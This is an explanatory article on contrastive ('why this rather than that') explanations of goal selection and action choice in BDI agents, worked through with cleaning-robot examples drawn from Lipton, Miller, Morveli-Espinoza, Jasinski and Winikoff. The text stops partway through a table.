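# Contrastive explanations of goal selection and action choice in autonomous agents

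## What does it mean to ask an agent "why this rather than that"?

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?" It gives only the factors that distinguish what happened from a named alternative. Philosophers developed the idea mostly in the 1980s to describe how people explain events to one another. Artificial intelligence researchers later adopted it as a way for machines to explain their decisions. Many of those machines are autonomous agents, which are robots and programs that sense their surroundings and decide what to do without an operator approving each step.

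A cleaning robot in an office building passes a dirty corridor and drives to the workshop to get a worn wheel replaced. Its owner asks, "Why did you go for repair rather than clean?" An hour later the robot returns and mops the corridor, and the owner asks, "Why did you mop rather than sweep?"

The morning's question is about goal selection, the step in which an agent decides which of its possible goals to commit to. The robot could have chosen cleaning but chose repair. A good answer might be that the wheel was about to fail, and that a robot with a broken wheel cannot clean anything. The later question is about action choice, the step in which an agent decides how to pursue a goal by picking a plan and then actions. Here the goal of a clean corridor is taken as given, and a good answer might be that someone had spilled coffee, which a brush does not remove. Neither answer would explain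 the robot's other choice.

### Fact and foil

Each of the owner's questions has two parts. The fact is what the agent did or chose (it mopped), and the foil is the alternative that the questioner compares it with (it could have swept). The word "foil" has become common in artificial intelligence partly through Miller's (2018) *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller's first finding was that people ask why an event happened instead of something else. He also found that people select one or two causes from a possibly infinite list and find causes more satisfying than statistics. When people explain something, they fit the explanation to what the listener already seems to believe.

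Questioners often leave the foil unspoken, and the answer may then address the wrong one. In *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), Miller retells a stock example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A journalist asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that that was where the money was. This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed at all. A robot faces the same problem when its owner asks only "Why did you mop the corridor?" The foil could be sweeping the corridor, mopping the kitchen, or going off to recharge, and each calls for a different answer.

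A foil also makes the answer shorter. In Miller's example, a program labels a photograph of a bird as a crow. An explanation of that label could cite the beak, feathers, wings and feet. If the question is why the program chose crow instead of magpie, the answer should leave these out because magpies have them too, and need only cite the magpie's white colouring.

### Lipton's difference condition

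Most of the computer science builds on the philosopher Peter Lipton's account of what an answer to such a question must contain. Lipton (1990), in *Contrastive Explanation*, starts from the view that to explain an event is to give its causes. But every event has too many causes to give them all. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton notes that the spark and the oxygen both caused the fire, yet normally only the spark explains it. Which cause explains an event can even depend on who is asking. An Indian peasant may blame a famine on drought, while an official of the World Health Organization may blame the government's failure to store food. According to Lipton, the two have different foils in mind. The drought explains why there was a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of stored food may explain why there was one in India rather than in other countries.

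His difference condition requires an explanation of why P rather than Q to cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of not-Q. Coffee on the corridor floor explains why the robot mopped the corridor rather than the kitchen if there was no coffee on the kitchen floor. If both floors had coffee on them, the corridor spill still caused the mopping but does not explain the contrast.

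Lipton arrived at the rule by rejecting two rivals. On one, which he calls the exclusion model, we explain the fact by itself and then note that it ruled out the foil. The philosopher Dennis Temple held a view of this kind, treating "why P rather than Q?" as equivalent to "why P and not Q?" Lipton objects, first, that facts and foils are often compatible. We can ask why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a late complication of syphilis, although Smith's illness did nothing to protect Jones. His second objection is that even when fact and foil exclude each other, the model makes every foil interchangeable. If Johnson won a race at high altitude, the altitude may explain why he beat Christie, who does badly in thin air, but not why he beat Williams, who is also a high-altitude specialist.

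The other rival came from David Lewis, who proposed that one should give a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q occurred. Lewis went to Monash University rather than to Oxford in 1979 because Monash invited him. He also went to Monash to be among friends, but he had friends in Oxford too, so that wish does not explain the contrast. Lipton replies that if both universities had invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still pass the test, since it would be a cause of his going to Monash and would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford, but it would not explain his choice.

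I think the reply is decisive, and it bears directly on what a machine should be allowed to offer as a reason.

A robot asked why it mopped rather than swept might answer that mopping gets the floor clean. This answer passes Lewis's test, because the fact that mopping cleans the floor would not have caused the robot to sweep. It fails Lipton's test if sweeping would have got the floor just as clean.

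Lipton admits that his account is unfinished. He has no general rule for which absent event counts as the "corresponding" one (though Cambridge's not inviting Lewis is clearly irrelevant), and none for cases with several differences, some of which favor opposite outcomes. A third gap matters most for agents. His account works better when there are two actual cases to compare, such as two patients or two floors, than for a thermometer whose mercury rose rather than fell, where there is only one. "Why did you mop rather than sweep?" raises the same problem. The robot did not sweep, so anyone who wants to compute an answer has to construct a history of sweeping.

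### Contrastive and counterfactual questions

Contrastive questions are easy to confuse with counterfactual ones because both require a robot to imagine a different course of events. "Why did you mop rather than sweep?" is contrastive, and its answer is a cause of something the robot did, whereas "What would you have done if the floor had been dry?" is counterfactual, and its answer is an outcome that did not happen. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026), a review of robots that explain themselves, places both kinds of question under imagining, the top rung of Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's "ladder of causation", above seeing and doing.

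The two questions call for reasoning in opposite directions, though. Answering the question about the dry floor means changing a cause and following its consequences forward. Answering the question about sweeping means starting from a different outcome and working back to what would have had to be different earlier. Lipton notes that backward reasoning is much vaguer. If a match had not lit, it is unclear whether anyone would still have struck it. A specific foil reduces the vagueness by narrowing the countless answers to "What would have been different if you had not mopped?" to the few that fit "if you had swept instead."

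Miller criticizes computer scientists for blurring the distinction. Machines have accepted "why not" questions for decades. Users of MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s, could ask why it had not done something. But Miller writes that most methods for answering such questions do not explicitly use the difference between fact and foil. Many give one full explanation of the fact and another of the foil, so the listener has to compare them. His terminology can be confusing here, because he calls every "rather than" question "counterfactual" on the ground that its foil is hypothetical.

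### Three forms of contrast

Miller adopts three forms of contrast from the philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber. A P-contrast compares a property that an object has with another that it might have had. An O-contrast compares two objects, and a T-contrast compares one object at two times. The foil is hypothetical in a P-contrast but actual in the other two. Each form can concern a goal or an action.

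| Form | Question about a goal | Question about an action |
|---|---|---|
| P-contrast: one object, two possible properties | Why did the robot go for repair rather than clean? | Why did it mop rather than sweep? |
| O-contrast: two objects | Why did this robot go for repair while the one upstairs cleaned? | Why did this robot mop while the one upstairs swept? |
| T-contrast: two times | Why did the robot go for repair today but clean yesterday? | Why did it mop today but sweep yesterday? |

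When a question compares two robots or two days, both events actually happened, and Miller calls such questions "bi-factual". The second event replaces the imagined alternative, so nobody has to work out what sweeping would have involved if yesterday's log records it. But two days differ in hundreds of ways, most of them irrelevant, so comparing logs still requires some knowledge of what causes what.

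Miller knew of no work in artificial intelligence that addressed bi-factual questions, although people do ask them. In a study he cites, some clinicians who used a diagnostic system in intensive care wanted to see past patients with symptoms similar to the current patient's but possibly a different diagnosis.

### Deliberation and means-ends reasoning

The table's two columns correspond to an old division in the study of practical reasoning, which is reasoning about what to do rather than what is true. An agent first deliberates, deciding what it wants to bring about, and then uses means-ends reasoning to work out how. The robot deliberates when it chooses between the wheel and the corridor, and it uses means-ends reasoning when it chooses between the mop and the brush.

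A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent has both phases built into its program. Its beliefs are its information about the world, its desires are goals it might pursue, and its intentions are the goals and plans it has committed to. The design goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in the 1980s that intentions have functions that beliefs and desires cannot perform. Once a person has settled on a goal, the intention tends to persist, prompts a search for ways to achieve the goal, and screens out options that conflict with it.

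In outline, a BDI program runs through a loop:

1. It reads its sensors and updates its beliefs. The wheel is worn, there is coffee in the corridor, and the water tank is full.
2. It works out which goals are now possible: repair the wheel, clean the corridor, recharge.
3. It commits to a goal, or to several that are compatible. This is deliberation.
4. It looks for a plan in a library that its programmers wrote in advance. Each plan has a trigger (the goal it serves), a context condition (what the agent must believe for the plan to apply) and a body of actions and subgoals. If several plans apply, the agent picks one. This is means-ends reasoning.
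5. It carries out a step of the plan and returns to the start.

An answer to "why repair rather than clean?" therefore has to come from the third step, where a program can check each goal's status, or how far it has advanced from possible to carried out. An answer to "why mop rather than sweep?" comes from the fourth step, where a program can search a goal-plan tree, which breaks a goal into subgoals and actions. In practice, many BDI programming languages do little at the third step. A goal arrives as an event, the agent adopts it, and the agent starts making real choices only when it selects a plan.

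*Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018) describes agents that keep deliberating about their goals while they run, and may change them when events do not match what their plans led them to expect. Such agents are meant for settings where the operator is often out of reach and nobody can specify the right goal for every situation in advance, such as missions by underwater vehicles that may lose contact for weeks.

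### Miller's structural model

Miller's structural model puts Lipton's rule, including the missing history, in a form that a program can use. It builds on the kind of causal model that Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed, which consists of variables and equations. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model. Every other variable has an equation that determines its value from the values of other variables. A situation is a model *M* together with one setting *u* of the exogenous variables, which gives every variable a definite value. To find out what would have happened otherwise, one sets a variable by hand, ignores its equation, and recalculates the rest.

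Roughly, a set of variable values causes an event if the values actually hold and the event actually occurs, if changing the values could have prevented the event, and if the set contains no unnecessary values. A contrastive cause pairs the values that some variables *X* actually have, *X = x*, with the values they would have had for the foil, *X = y*. In Miller's definition, this pair must meet five conditions.

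1. *X = x* is at least part of a cause of the fact.
2. The foil did not happen.
3. There is some change to the model's variables under which the foil would have happened, with *X = y* as at least part of its cause.
4. The two halves of the pair have no values in common.
5. *X* is as large as it can be while the other conditions hold.

The third condition supplies the history that the thermometer lacked, and the fourth is Lipton's difference condition. One of Miller's examples is a program that sorts pictures of spiders and insects and labels a picture of a seven-legged spider "unknown". The contrastive cause of the label being "unknown" rather than "spider" is the pair "seven legs, eight legs". The number of eyes is not part of the cause because it is the same in both cases.

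An explanation, unlike a contrastive cause, depends on what the questioner knows. Halpern and Pearl treat an explanation as information that someone lacks, and they represent the questioner's knowledge as the set of situations the questioner still considers possible. Miller does the same. The questioner must accept that the fact happened and the foil did not. The explanation is the smallest part of the contrastive cause that, added to what the questioner knows, establishes the difference, and it must include something the questioner was unsure of. The same event can therefore have one contrastive cause but different explanations for different people.

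Miller tries this out on an abstract planner with three actions. The right-hand column below dresses them up as the cleaning robot's.

| Action | Precondition | What it achieves | As the cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | P1 | G1 and G3 | Mopping needs a full tank; it removes stains and makes the floor presentable |
| A2 | P2 | G2 and G3 | Sweeping needs a brush; it removes dust and makes the floor presentable |
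| A3 | none | P2 | Fitting the brush makes sweeping possible |

The equations describe when the planner selects an action. It selects A1 if P1 holds and G1 or G3 is a goal:

A1 = P1 ∧ (G1 ∨ G3)

A2 = P2 ∧ (G2 ∨ G3)

It selects A3 when it needs to make P2 true.

Now suppose G1 is the only goal and both preconditions hold. The robot has orders to remove stains, its tank is full and its brush is on. The equations make A1 true and A2 false, so it mops. To explain why it did A1 rather than A2, we can consider swapping the goals, so that G2 is a goal and G1 is not, which would give A2 without A1. This swap is the contrastive cause. If the owner already knows that removing stains was a goal but is unsure about everything else, the explanation reduces to the other half of the pair, that G2 was not a goal. The answer to the owner's question about an action is therefore a fact about goals: the robot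 mopped rather than swept because nobody had given it the goal of removing dust.

Miller's own version makes G3 a goal as well, but the example only works with G3 left out. With G3 included, the equations taken literally would select A2 along with A1, since the brush is on and sweeping also makes a floor presentable. A sensible planner would skip the sweeping because mopping already achieves G3, but the equations have no term for that. The equations also seem to allow a second contrastive cause, in which P1 takes the place of G1, because an empty tank would have stopped the mopping just as well as a dropped goal. Both causes include the missing goal G2, because without it (and without G3) the planner never selects A2.

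A bi-factual question about the same planner gets a different sort of answer. Suppose G3, a presentable floor, is the only goal on both Monday and Tuesday. On Monday the tank is full and the brush is off, so the robot mops. On Tuesday the tank is empty and the brush is on, so it sweeps. If the owner asks why the robot mopped on Monday but swept on Tuesday, the explanation cites only preconditions, namely the states of the tank and the brush. It leaves out the goal, even if the owner doesn't know it, because the goal was the same on both days and so doesn't explain the difference.

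In Miller's last case, the goal is G2 and the robot fits its brush. The question is why it chose A3 (fitting the brush) rather than A2 (sweeping). Some owners need no explanation, because they know the goals and know that sweeping requires a brush, so they can work out that the brush was off. An owner who does not know that sweeping requires a brush needs to be told both this rule and that the brush was off.

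Miller grants that nobody can prove a definition like this correct. He supports it with worked examples and with theorems showing that it is consistent with accepted accounts of contrastive explanation, but he reports no experiment with people. He also mentions in passing that the equations in the planning example cover only how the planner selects actions, while the goals come from exogenous variables. An owner who learns that the robot did not sweep because removing dust was not a goal may well ask why it was not, and the model has no equation for answering that.

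## How can an agent explain why it committed to one goal rather than another?

To explain to its owner why it had no goal of removing dust, the robot needs a record of which goals it considered, which of them conflicted, and how it resolved the conflicts. Miller's planner does not keep such a record. Researchers at the Federal University of Technology of Paraná in Brazil have proposed two ways to generate explanations from one. Their argumentation method treats plans as arguments that attack one another, and explains a goal by listing the arguments for and against pursuing it. Their status method tracks each goal through a series of stages, and explains why it reached a given stage but did not advance to the next. Both use a cleaning robot as the example.

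### Plans as arguments

*An Argumentation-Based Approach for Explaining Goal Selection in Intelligent Agents* (Morveli-Espinoza, Tacla and Jasinski, 2020) describes a robot called Bob that notices dirt in one cell of a floor and a defect in itself at the same moment. Cleaning the cell and being fixed are both pursuable goals, meaning that Bob could commit to either. If it cannot commit to both, it has to drop one, and someone may later want to know why.

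The method comes from formal argumentation, a branch of logic that represents a dispute as a graph. Each point in the graph is an argument, and arrows run from arguments to the arguments they attack. Bob's arguments are its plans. A plan has the shape of a tree, with beliefs, resources, actions and subgoals as premises and a goal as the conclusion, so it amounts to an argument that the goal is within reach. Plans attack each other when they conflict, and an earlier theory by Cristiano Castelfranchi and Fabio Paglieri supplies three kinds of conflict:

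- In a conflict of outcome ("terminal incompatibility"), the plans lead to states of affairs that cannot hold together.
- In a conflict over resources, the agent has enough for either plan but not for both.
- In a conflict by redundancy ("superfluity"), the plans achieve the same goal, so carrying out both would be a waste.

Bob has 90 units of battery left and four plans.

| Goal | Plan | Battery needed |
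|---|---|---|
| Clean the cell | Pick up the dirt | 70 |
| Clean the cell | Mop | 60 |
| Be fixed | Drive to the workshop | 30 |
| Be fixed | Wait for a mechanic to come | 0 |

Picking up the dirt and driving to the workshop would take 100 units, so these plans conflict over resources. Mopping and driving would take exactly the 90 units Bob has. But Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues also stipulate that driving to the workshop conflicts in outcome with either way of cleaning, presumably because Bob cannot be in two places at once. The two ways of cleaning make each other redundant, and so do the two ways of getting fixed. Of the two repair plans, only the mechanic's visit is compatible with both cleaning plans.

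However, Bob commits to goals, and a goal may have several plans. One goal attacks another only if every plan for the first conflicts with every plan for the second. Cleaning and being fixed therefore do not conflict, since Bob can clean while a mechanic is on the way. Bob does both in the worked example, which contradicts the paper's opening story, where it drops the cleaning to get itself fixed.

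The method also counts subgoals as goals, so Bob has five to choose among: cleaning the cell, mopping, picking up the dirt, being fixed, and being in the workshop. Being in the workshop conflicts with cleaning the cell, mopping, and picking up the dirt. Mopping also conflicts with picking up the dirt. Being fixed doesn't conflict with any of the other goals.

### Choosing the best set

Each goal has a preference value above 0 and no higher than 1. Mopping has 0.8, cleaning and picking up have 0.75 each, and being fixed and being in the workshop have 0.6 each. When two goals conflict, only the attack by the goal with the higher value succeeds. Mopping thus successfully attacks picking up, and all three cleaning goals successfully attack being in the workshop. (Read literally, the definition would cancel both attacks between goals of equal value, and the robot could then pursue two goals that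 it cannot achieve together. A later rule for ties makes sense only if both attacks survive.)

Bob then lists every set of goals in which no goal attacks another. There are 14 of these conflict-free sets, counting the empty one. Seven leave out the goal of being fixed. Adding that goal to each of them gives the other seven and raises each total by 0.6.

| Goals in the set | Total value | Total with "be fixed" added |
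|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.60 |
| Be in the workshop | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Clean | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| Pick up | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| Mop | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| Clean, pick up | 1.50 | 2.10 |
| Clean, mop | 1.55 | 2.15 |

Bob pursues the set with the highest total, so it cleans the cell by mopping and gets fixed. The set does not include going to the workshop, so the mechanic has to come. If no mechanic were available, every plan for being fixed would conflict with every plan for cleaning. With the same values, Bob would then clean the cell (1.55) and stay broken rather than go to the workshop for repair (1.20).

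The direction of the arrows does not affect this choice, because a set is conflict-free only if no arrow joins two of its members in either direction. The preference values affect the choice when Bob adds them up. The sum counts cleaning twice, once as a goal and once as the mopping that achieves it. Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues mention that one could count only the main goals. Bob would then face a tie, because cleaning and being fixed total 1.35 whether it mops, picks up the dirt, or commits to neither.

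### Answering WHY and WHY_NOT

Users can ask Bob why it pursues goal g, written WHY(g), or why it does not, written WHY_NOT(g). To answer, Bob runs a second round of argument about its own decision. It turns the graph into beliefs, such as the belief that mopping and picking up conflict by redundancy, or that mopping has the higher value. It then applies six rules to draw conclusions from these beliefs.

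| What Bob believes | What Bob concludes |
|---|---|
| x conflicts with no other goal | It pursues x |
| x conflicts with y and has the higher value | It pursues x |
| x conflicts with y and has the higher value | It does not pursue y |
| x conflicts with y and their values are equal | It pursues x |
| x is in the set with the highest total | It pursues x |
| x is not in the set with the highest total | It does not pursue x |

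In the example, Bob forms 18 beliefs, and the rules yield 14 small arguments. For each goal, Bob gathers the arguments that it pursues the goal and those that it does not. When these conflict, an argument about the set with the highest total wins, because that set determined Bob's choice. A complete explanation contains every argument about the goal and records which ones defeat which. A partial explanation contains only the undefeated arguments.

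Suppose a user asks why Bob is not picking up the dirt. One argument supports picking it up, because that goal conflicts with being in the workshop and has a higher value. Two arguments oppose it. Mopping conflicts with picking up and has a higher value, and picking up is not in the set of goals with the highest total value. The partial explanation contains only the two opposing arguments, written in what the researchers call a pseudo-natural language ("pickup(5,5) is less preferable than mop(5,5)"). The complete explanation also includes the defeated argument. Bob's other four goals have no defeated arguments, so their partial and complete explanations are identical.

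Some of the reasons in these answers made no difference to what Bob did. When a user asks why Bob is not going to the workshop, it cites conflicts with cleaning, mopping and picking up. But Bob had dropped the goal of picking up, so that goal cannot have kept it from going to the workshop. When a user asks why Bob is getting fixed, it replies that this goal has no incompatibility, but doesn't mention that this is only because of the mechanic.

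Under the rule for ties, the explanation for the robot's pursuing x is that x and y had the same value, which would explain pursuing y equally well. This fails Lipton's difference condition because the supposed cause, equal value, applies to both goals.

The method also has trouble when a goal loses to several others together. Suppose that a goal worth 0.9 conflicts with two goals worth 0.6 each, and that these two are compatible. Together they are worth 1.2, so the robot pursues them, although it values the single goal above either one. Every argument about a pair of goals now points the wrong way, and the argument about the best set defeats them all. What remains of the partial explanation is that the goal was not in the set with the highest utility. The user does not learn which goals beat it, or that neither could have done so alone. (The graph also compares goals only in pairs, so it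 misses a conflict among three goals when the battery would suffice for any two of them.)

The method is also not contrastive in form, because a user can name the goal in question but not a foil. A user with one rival goal in mind therefore gets a list of all the rivals. Bob does have the information needed for a contrastive answer. To explain why it is cleaning rather than going to the workshop, it could pick out the one argument that mentions both goals.

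### Four statuses

So far, we have classified goals only as pursuable or pursued. Castelfranchi and Paglieri's theory divides the path from wish to action into four stages, and a goal gains a new status at the end of each.

| Stage | Status gained | What the goal needs | Example: mopping a cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | Active | A belief that motivates it | There is liquid dirt in the cell |
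| Evaluation | Pursuable | No belief that stands in its way | The battery is not too low |
| Deliberation | Chosen | To survive conflicts with other goals | The robot ranks mopping above sweeping |
| Checking | Executive | A belief that the means are at hand | The robot has a plan it can carry out |

The statuses build on one another, so a goal that stops being active cannot stay pursuable or chosen. Jasinski compares them to the discs in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where smaller discs rest on larger ones. In the usual BDI vocabulary, an active goal is roughly a desire and an executive goal is roughly an intention.

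In *Goal Reasoning and Explanations Generation in BDI-extended Agents*, Morveli-Espinoza, Nieves and colleagues extend the argumentation method to all four stages. At each stage, the agent builds arguments for and against letting a goal pass. It stores these arguments so that it can later retrace how the goal reached its current status. The researchers prove that arguments support every change of status. A user can now ask about a particular stage. In their example, a user asks why an agent activated the goal of taking a man to hospital. The agent was also considering sending him to a shelter, and the arguments for the two goals attack each other. But the user still cannot ask why the agent activated one goal rather than the other.

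### Contrasting one status with another

The status method adds a foil. Jasinski (2022) sets out the full method in *Geração de explicações contrastivas para seleção de objetivos em agentes BDI*, a master's thesis written in English. Jasinski, Morveli-Espinoza and Tacla (2023) present the part that deals with a single goal in *Towards Generating P-Contrastive Explanations for Goal Selection in Extended-BDI Agents*. This part answers questions of the form "Why is goal g at this status rather than that one?" The fact is the goal's actual status, and the foil is another status that the same goal might have had.

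The program needs four things from the agent:

1. an execution log, with an entry for each cycle of reasoning that lists the goals that changed status and the beliefs that the agent added or removed;
2. a list of causes, drawn from the agent's rules and plans, that links beliefs to the goals they support or block;
3. a function that ranks any two goals by preference;
4. a function that reports whether two goals conflict.

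The program uses the log to reconstruct what the agent believed when it made a decision. It starts from the initial beliefs and replays the recorded changes, stopping one cycle before the decision because the agent updates its beliefs only after deliberating.

Jasinski distinguishes three patterns in how goals pass or fail a stage. At activation and checking, the agent looks for supporting beliefs, so a goal stuck there lacks one. At evaluation, it looks for blocking beliefs, so a goal stuck there has at least one. At deliberation, it compares conflicting goals by preference.

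In the formulas for the first two patterns, KB is the agent's knowledge base, meaning everything it believes, including what follows from its rules. The sets of beliefs that support the goal are written causes(g), and the sets that block it are written causes(¬g). Two functions trace these causes back to presumptions, which are beliefs the agent holds without deriving them from others. The function c_pre groups the presumptions of each cause, because a cause takes effect only if all of them are true. The function d_pre lists them separately, because removing any one disables the cause.

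| Question | If the stage looks for support | If the stage looks for blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Why has the goal not advanced? | c_pre(causes(g)) − KB: the support that is missing | d_pre(causes(¬g)) ∩ KB: the blocks that are present |
| Why has the goal not gone back? | d_pre(causes(g)) ∩ KB: the support that is present | c_pre(causes(¬g)) − KB: the blocks that are missing |

Restricting the answer to presumptions is practical because people can often change a presumption without knowing anything about agents, for example by moving an object out of the robot's path.

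### Why the robot did not mop

The thesis tries the method on a robot that cleans a small grid of cells. Liquid dirt lies in cells (2,2) and (3,2) and solid dirt in cell (3,4). The robot mops up liquid dirt and sweeps up solid dirt. This is the start of its day:

| Cycle | What the robot did | Battery afterwards | Storage filled afterwards | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 75 | 65 | |
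| 1 | Mopped (2,2) | 35 | 85 | The mop broke |
| 2 | Swept (3,4) | 5 | 95 | |
| 3 | Recharged | 100 | 95 | |
| 4 | Emptied its storage | 90 | 0 | |
| 5 | Rested | 90 | 0 | A spare mop arrived |
| 6 | Replaced the mop | 90 | 0 | Solid dirt appeared in (4,2) |
| 7 | Mopped (3,2) | 50 | 20 | |

At cycle 2, the goal of mopping cell (3,2), written mop(3,2), was active but had not advanced to executive. The program works out why as follows.

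1. It replaces "executive" with "pursuable". The goal failed at the first stage after activation, so the explanation has to come from there.
2. It replays the log through cycle 1. At that point the robot believed that its battery stood at 35 and its storage at 85, that the mop was broken, and that there was liquid dirt in (3,2).
3. It picks the formula. Evaluation looks for blocks and the goal has not advanced, so the formula is d_pre(causes(¬g)) ∩ KB.
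4. It looks up what blocks mopping. There are three causes: a battery below 40, storage filled to 80 or more, and a broken mop. The rule for each also includes the belief that there is liquid dirt in the cell.
5. It lists the presumptions separately and keeps those that the robot held. The robot held all of them.

The output is therefore a set of four beliefs: the mop is broken, the battery is below 40, the storage is at 80 or more, and there is liquid dirt in (3,2). Jasinski treats the last belief as insignificant. It gave the robot the goal of mopping, and it appears among the blocks only because the programmer wanted to keep those rules from firing when there was nothing to mop.

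A second procedure then searches for the smallest sets of beliefs that account for everything in the question. It follows the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that a speaker should be as informative as the exchange requires and no more. Since this question concerns a single goal, each of the four beliefs is a possible explanation by itself, and someone still has to pick one. The thesis reviews ten criteria for choosing, such as preferring causes that are abnormal or that the listener can control, but does not apply any of them.

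That gap is more serious than it may seem. Jasinski describes the explanation as the beliefs whose absence would have let the goal advance, but none of the three real obstacles fits that description individually. If the owner had heard only about the broken mop and had replaced it immediately, the robot still would not have mopped, because its battery was too low and its storage too full. In the log, the robot had recharged and emptied its storage by cycle 5, but it rested because the mop was broken, with liquid dirt still in (3,2). It mopped the cell only after all three obstacles were gone. The only single belief whose removal would lift every block is the belief in the liquid dirt, and without that there would be nothing to mop. A correct answer would give all three obstacles together.

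### Why a goal has not gone back

The second row of formulas above follows the thesis. The 2023 chapter by Jasinski and colleagues has g and ¬g swapped in both formulas, but a test on the same robot shows that the thesis version is correct.

The goal of sweeping cell (3,4) advanced from active to pursuable at cycle 2. Suppose the owner asks why it didn't remain active. A battery below 30 or storage filled to 90 or more would have blocked it, but neither was the case. The thesis formula returns missing blocks, so it returns exactly these two conditions. The chapter's formula returns missing support instead. The only support sweeping needs is solid dirt in the cell, which the robot believed was there, so this formula returns an empty set.

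In the support column, the chapter's version would look for blocking beliefs that are present. For the same sweeping goal, it returns the right belief, that there is solid dirt in the cell, only because the programmer repeated that belief in the blocking rules.

The accompanying prose in both the thesis and the chapter contains a separate error. For stages that check for support, the thesis formula collects supporting beliefs that are already present, which would send the goal back only if they were absent. The prose instead describes them as beliefs that would have sent the goal back if they had been present. Jasinski describes the parallel case for two goals correctly.

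### Comparing two goals

The 2023 chapter covers only questions that compare two statuses of one goal. A rival goal appears in its answers only as the winner or loser of a conflict that the robot settled by preference. The thesis also covers questions that compare two goals, two times, or both.

One of its questions is why the robot swept (3,4) at cycle 2 while mop(3,2) was only active. This robot ranks mopping above sweeping, but mopping never reached the stage at which the robot compares preferences, so preference can't explain the choice. The program instead collects the blocks that were present on mopping and those that were absent on sweeping, and keeps those of a kind that both goals have, which leaves two. The battery, at 35, was sufficient for sweeping, which needs 30, but not for mopping, which needs 40. The storage, at 85, was below the limit of 90 for sweeping but above the limit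 of 80 for mopping.

This answer omits the broken mop because no rule about sweeping mentions a broken part. Lipton did not specify which absent event counts as the "corresponding" one. This approach tries to settle the question by treating two beliefs as corresponding if they use the same predicate, whatever it applies to. The problem is that the answer then depends on how the programmer wrote the rules. Jasinski says the robot needs a working vacuum to sweep but gives it no rule to that effect. If there were a rule that a broken vacuum blocks sweeping, both goals would share the predicate "broken", and the answer would include the broken mop even though the robot's day would be the same. Battery and storage count as the same kind of thing because the program writes both with the predicate "have".

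Sometimes two goals have no predicate in common. For example, the owner might ask why the robot rested at cycle 5 instead of sweeping cell (4,2). Resting requires no supporting belief, so there is nothing to compare and the set is empty. The program then answers the simpler question of why sweeping (4,2) was not active. The reason is that the robot knew of no solid dirt there.

Comparing one goal at two times gives a clearer explanation. When asked why the robot replaced its mop at cycle 6 but not at cycle 2, the program returns a single belief, that no spare mop was available at cycle 2. The robot held this belief at cycle 2 but not at cycle 6, and nothing else prevented the replacement at cycle 2. The owner can also act on this explanation by keeping a spare mop in the workshop.

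### When preference decides

If both goals are pursuable and only one becomes chosen, the program turns to preference. It goes through a list of statements and gives the first that is true. To explain why goal A became chosen while goal B did not, it tries these in order:

1. A conflicts with no other goal, while B does.
2. A and B conflict, and A ranks higher.
3. A is compatible with some other goal that conflicts with B and ranks above it.
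4. The robot prefers the set of goals it selected, which includes A, to a set that includes B.

The fourth statement handles the case that the argumentation method explained so poorly, in which two modest goals together beat a more valuable one.

Suppose the owner asks why the robot with the worn wheel went for repair rather than cleaning, when the two goals conflict and nothing blocks either. The status method gives the explanation that the goals conflict and the robot ranks repair higher. This answer is contrastive and may be true, but the owner could have guessed it. A better answer is that the worn wheel would soon have stopped the robot from cleaning at all. The status method cannot produce that answer because it treats the ranking as given. In the thesis, the ranking is mostly the order in which the developer listed the goals, with replacing parts at the top and resting at the bottom,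 and in the argumentation method it is a column of numbers.

The ranking can even be made up. Jasinski wants the method to work for agents that have no preferences, including agents that pick their goals at random. The programmer of such an agent has to declare that the goals it selected rank above those it did not. A robot that chose repair at random would then explain that it preferred repair. This explanation would be consistent with the log but unfaithful, because the preference played no part in the choice.

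### What the agent's program has to contain

Jasinski acknowledges that the explanations depend on how the developer wrote the agent. The thesis compares two versions of the cleaning robot that behave the same way, both written in AgentSpeak, a common BDI programming language. In one version, the robot adopts the goal of cleaning a cell whenever it comes to believe that the cell contains dirt, so the goal can be traced to that belief. In the other, the robot has the goal from the start, and no belief in its program explains why. Since many BDI programs receive their goals from outside, as events or messages, the method would often explain little about why a goal arose.

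The developer also has to supply the list of causes and the functions for preference and conflict. If these do not match how the agent deliberates, the explanations will be wrong, and the method would not detect the mismatch.

An owner will ask "Why didn't you mop over there?", but the formal version of that question is why mop(3,2) was active rather than executive at cycle 2. Jasinski leaves translating between the two to future work, along with choosing among the possible explanations and putting the chosen one into words. The argumentation method does produce sentences. No published experiment has tested either method with users, and the evidence for both consists of worked examples.

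The nearest successor, *Ex-Plan* (Davies and Esfandiari, 2026), also uses an agent's log to answer contrastive questions, but these are about what the agent did to pursue a goal. The program reports when the alternative became impossible. If a household robot orders beer instead of getting one from the fridge, for instance, the program cites the log entry in which the robot stopped believing that there was beer in the fridge. A similar step would improve the status method, whose log already records that the mop broke at cycle 1, while the robot was mopping cell (2,2). *Ex-Plan* applies this step to actions, changes of belief and subgoals, but does not address the choice between top-level goals.

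## How can an agent with explicit beliefs and plans explain one action over another?

Once a BDI agent has settled on a goal, the reasons for its action are easy to find but hard to narrow down to a few. Every action depends on the goals above it, the conditions that made its plan usable, the state of each rival plan, and the success of every earlier step.

Winikoff's *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) collects every reason for an action and then removes those that have no bearing on the foil, the alternative the agent did not choose. *Ex-Plan* (Davies and Esfandiari, 2026) instead compares the plan the agent used with one that would have produced the foil, to find the log entry recording what ruled out the foil.

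### Goal-plan trees

Winikoff's method works on a goal-plan tree, with a goal at the top and the subgoals and actions that could achieve it below. Actions are the leaves of the tree, and each has a precondition that must hold beforehand and a postcondition that holds afterwards. A goal has one or more branches, and a branch can have a condition that the agent must believe before taking it. The goal's type determines how many of its branches the agent carries out.

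| Type | What the agent does | Example from a cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| all | Every branch, in any order | Recharge and empty the storage |
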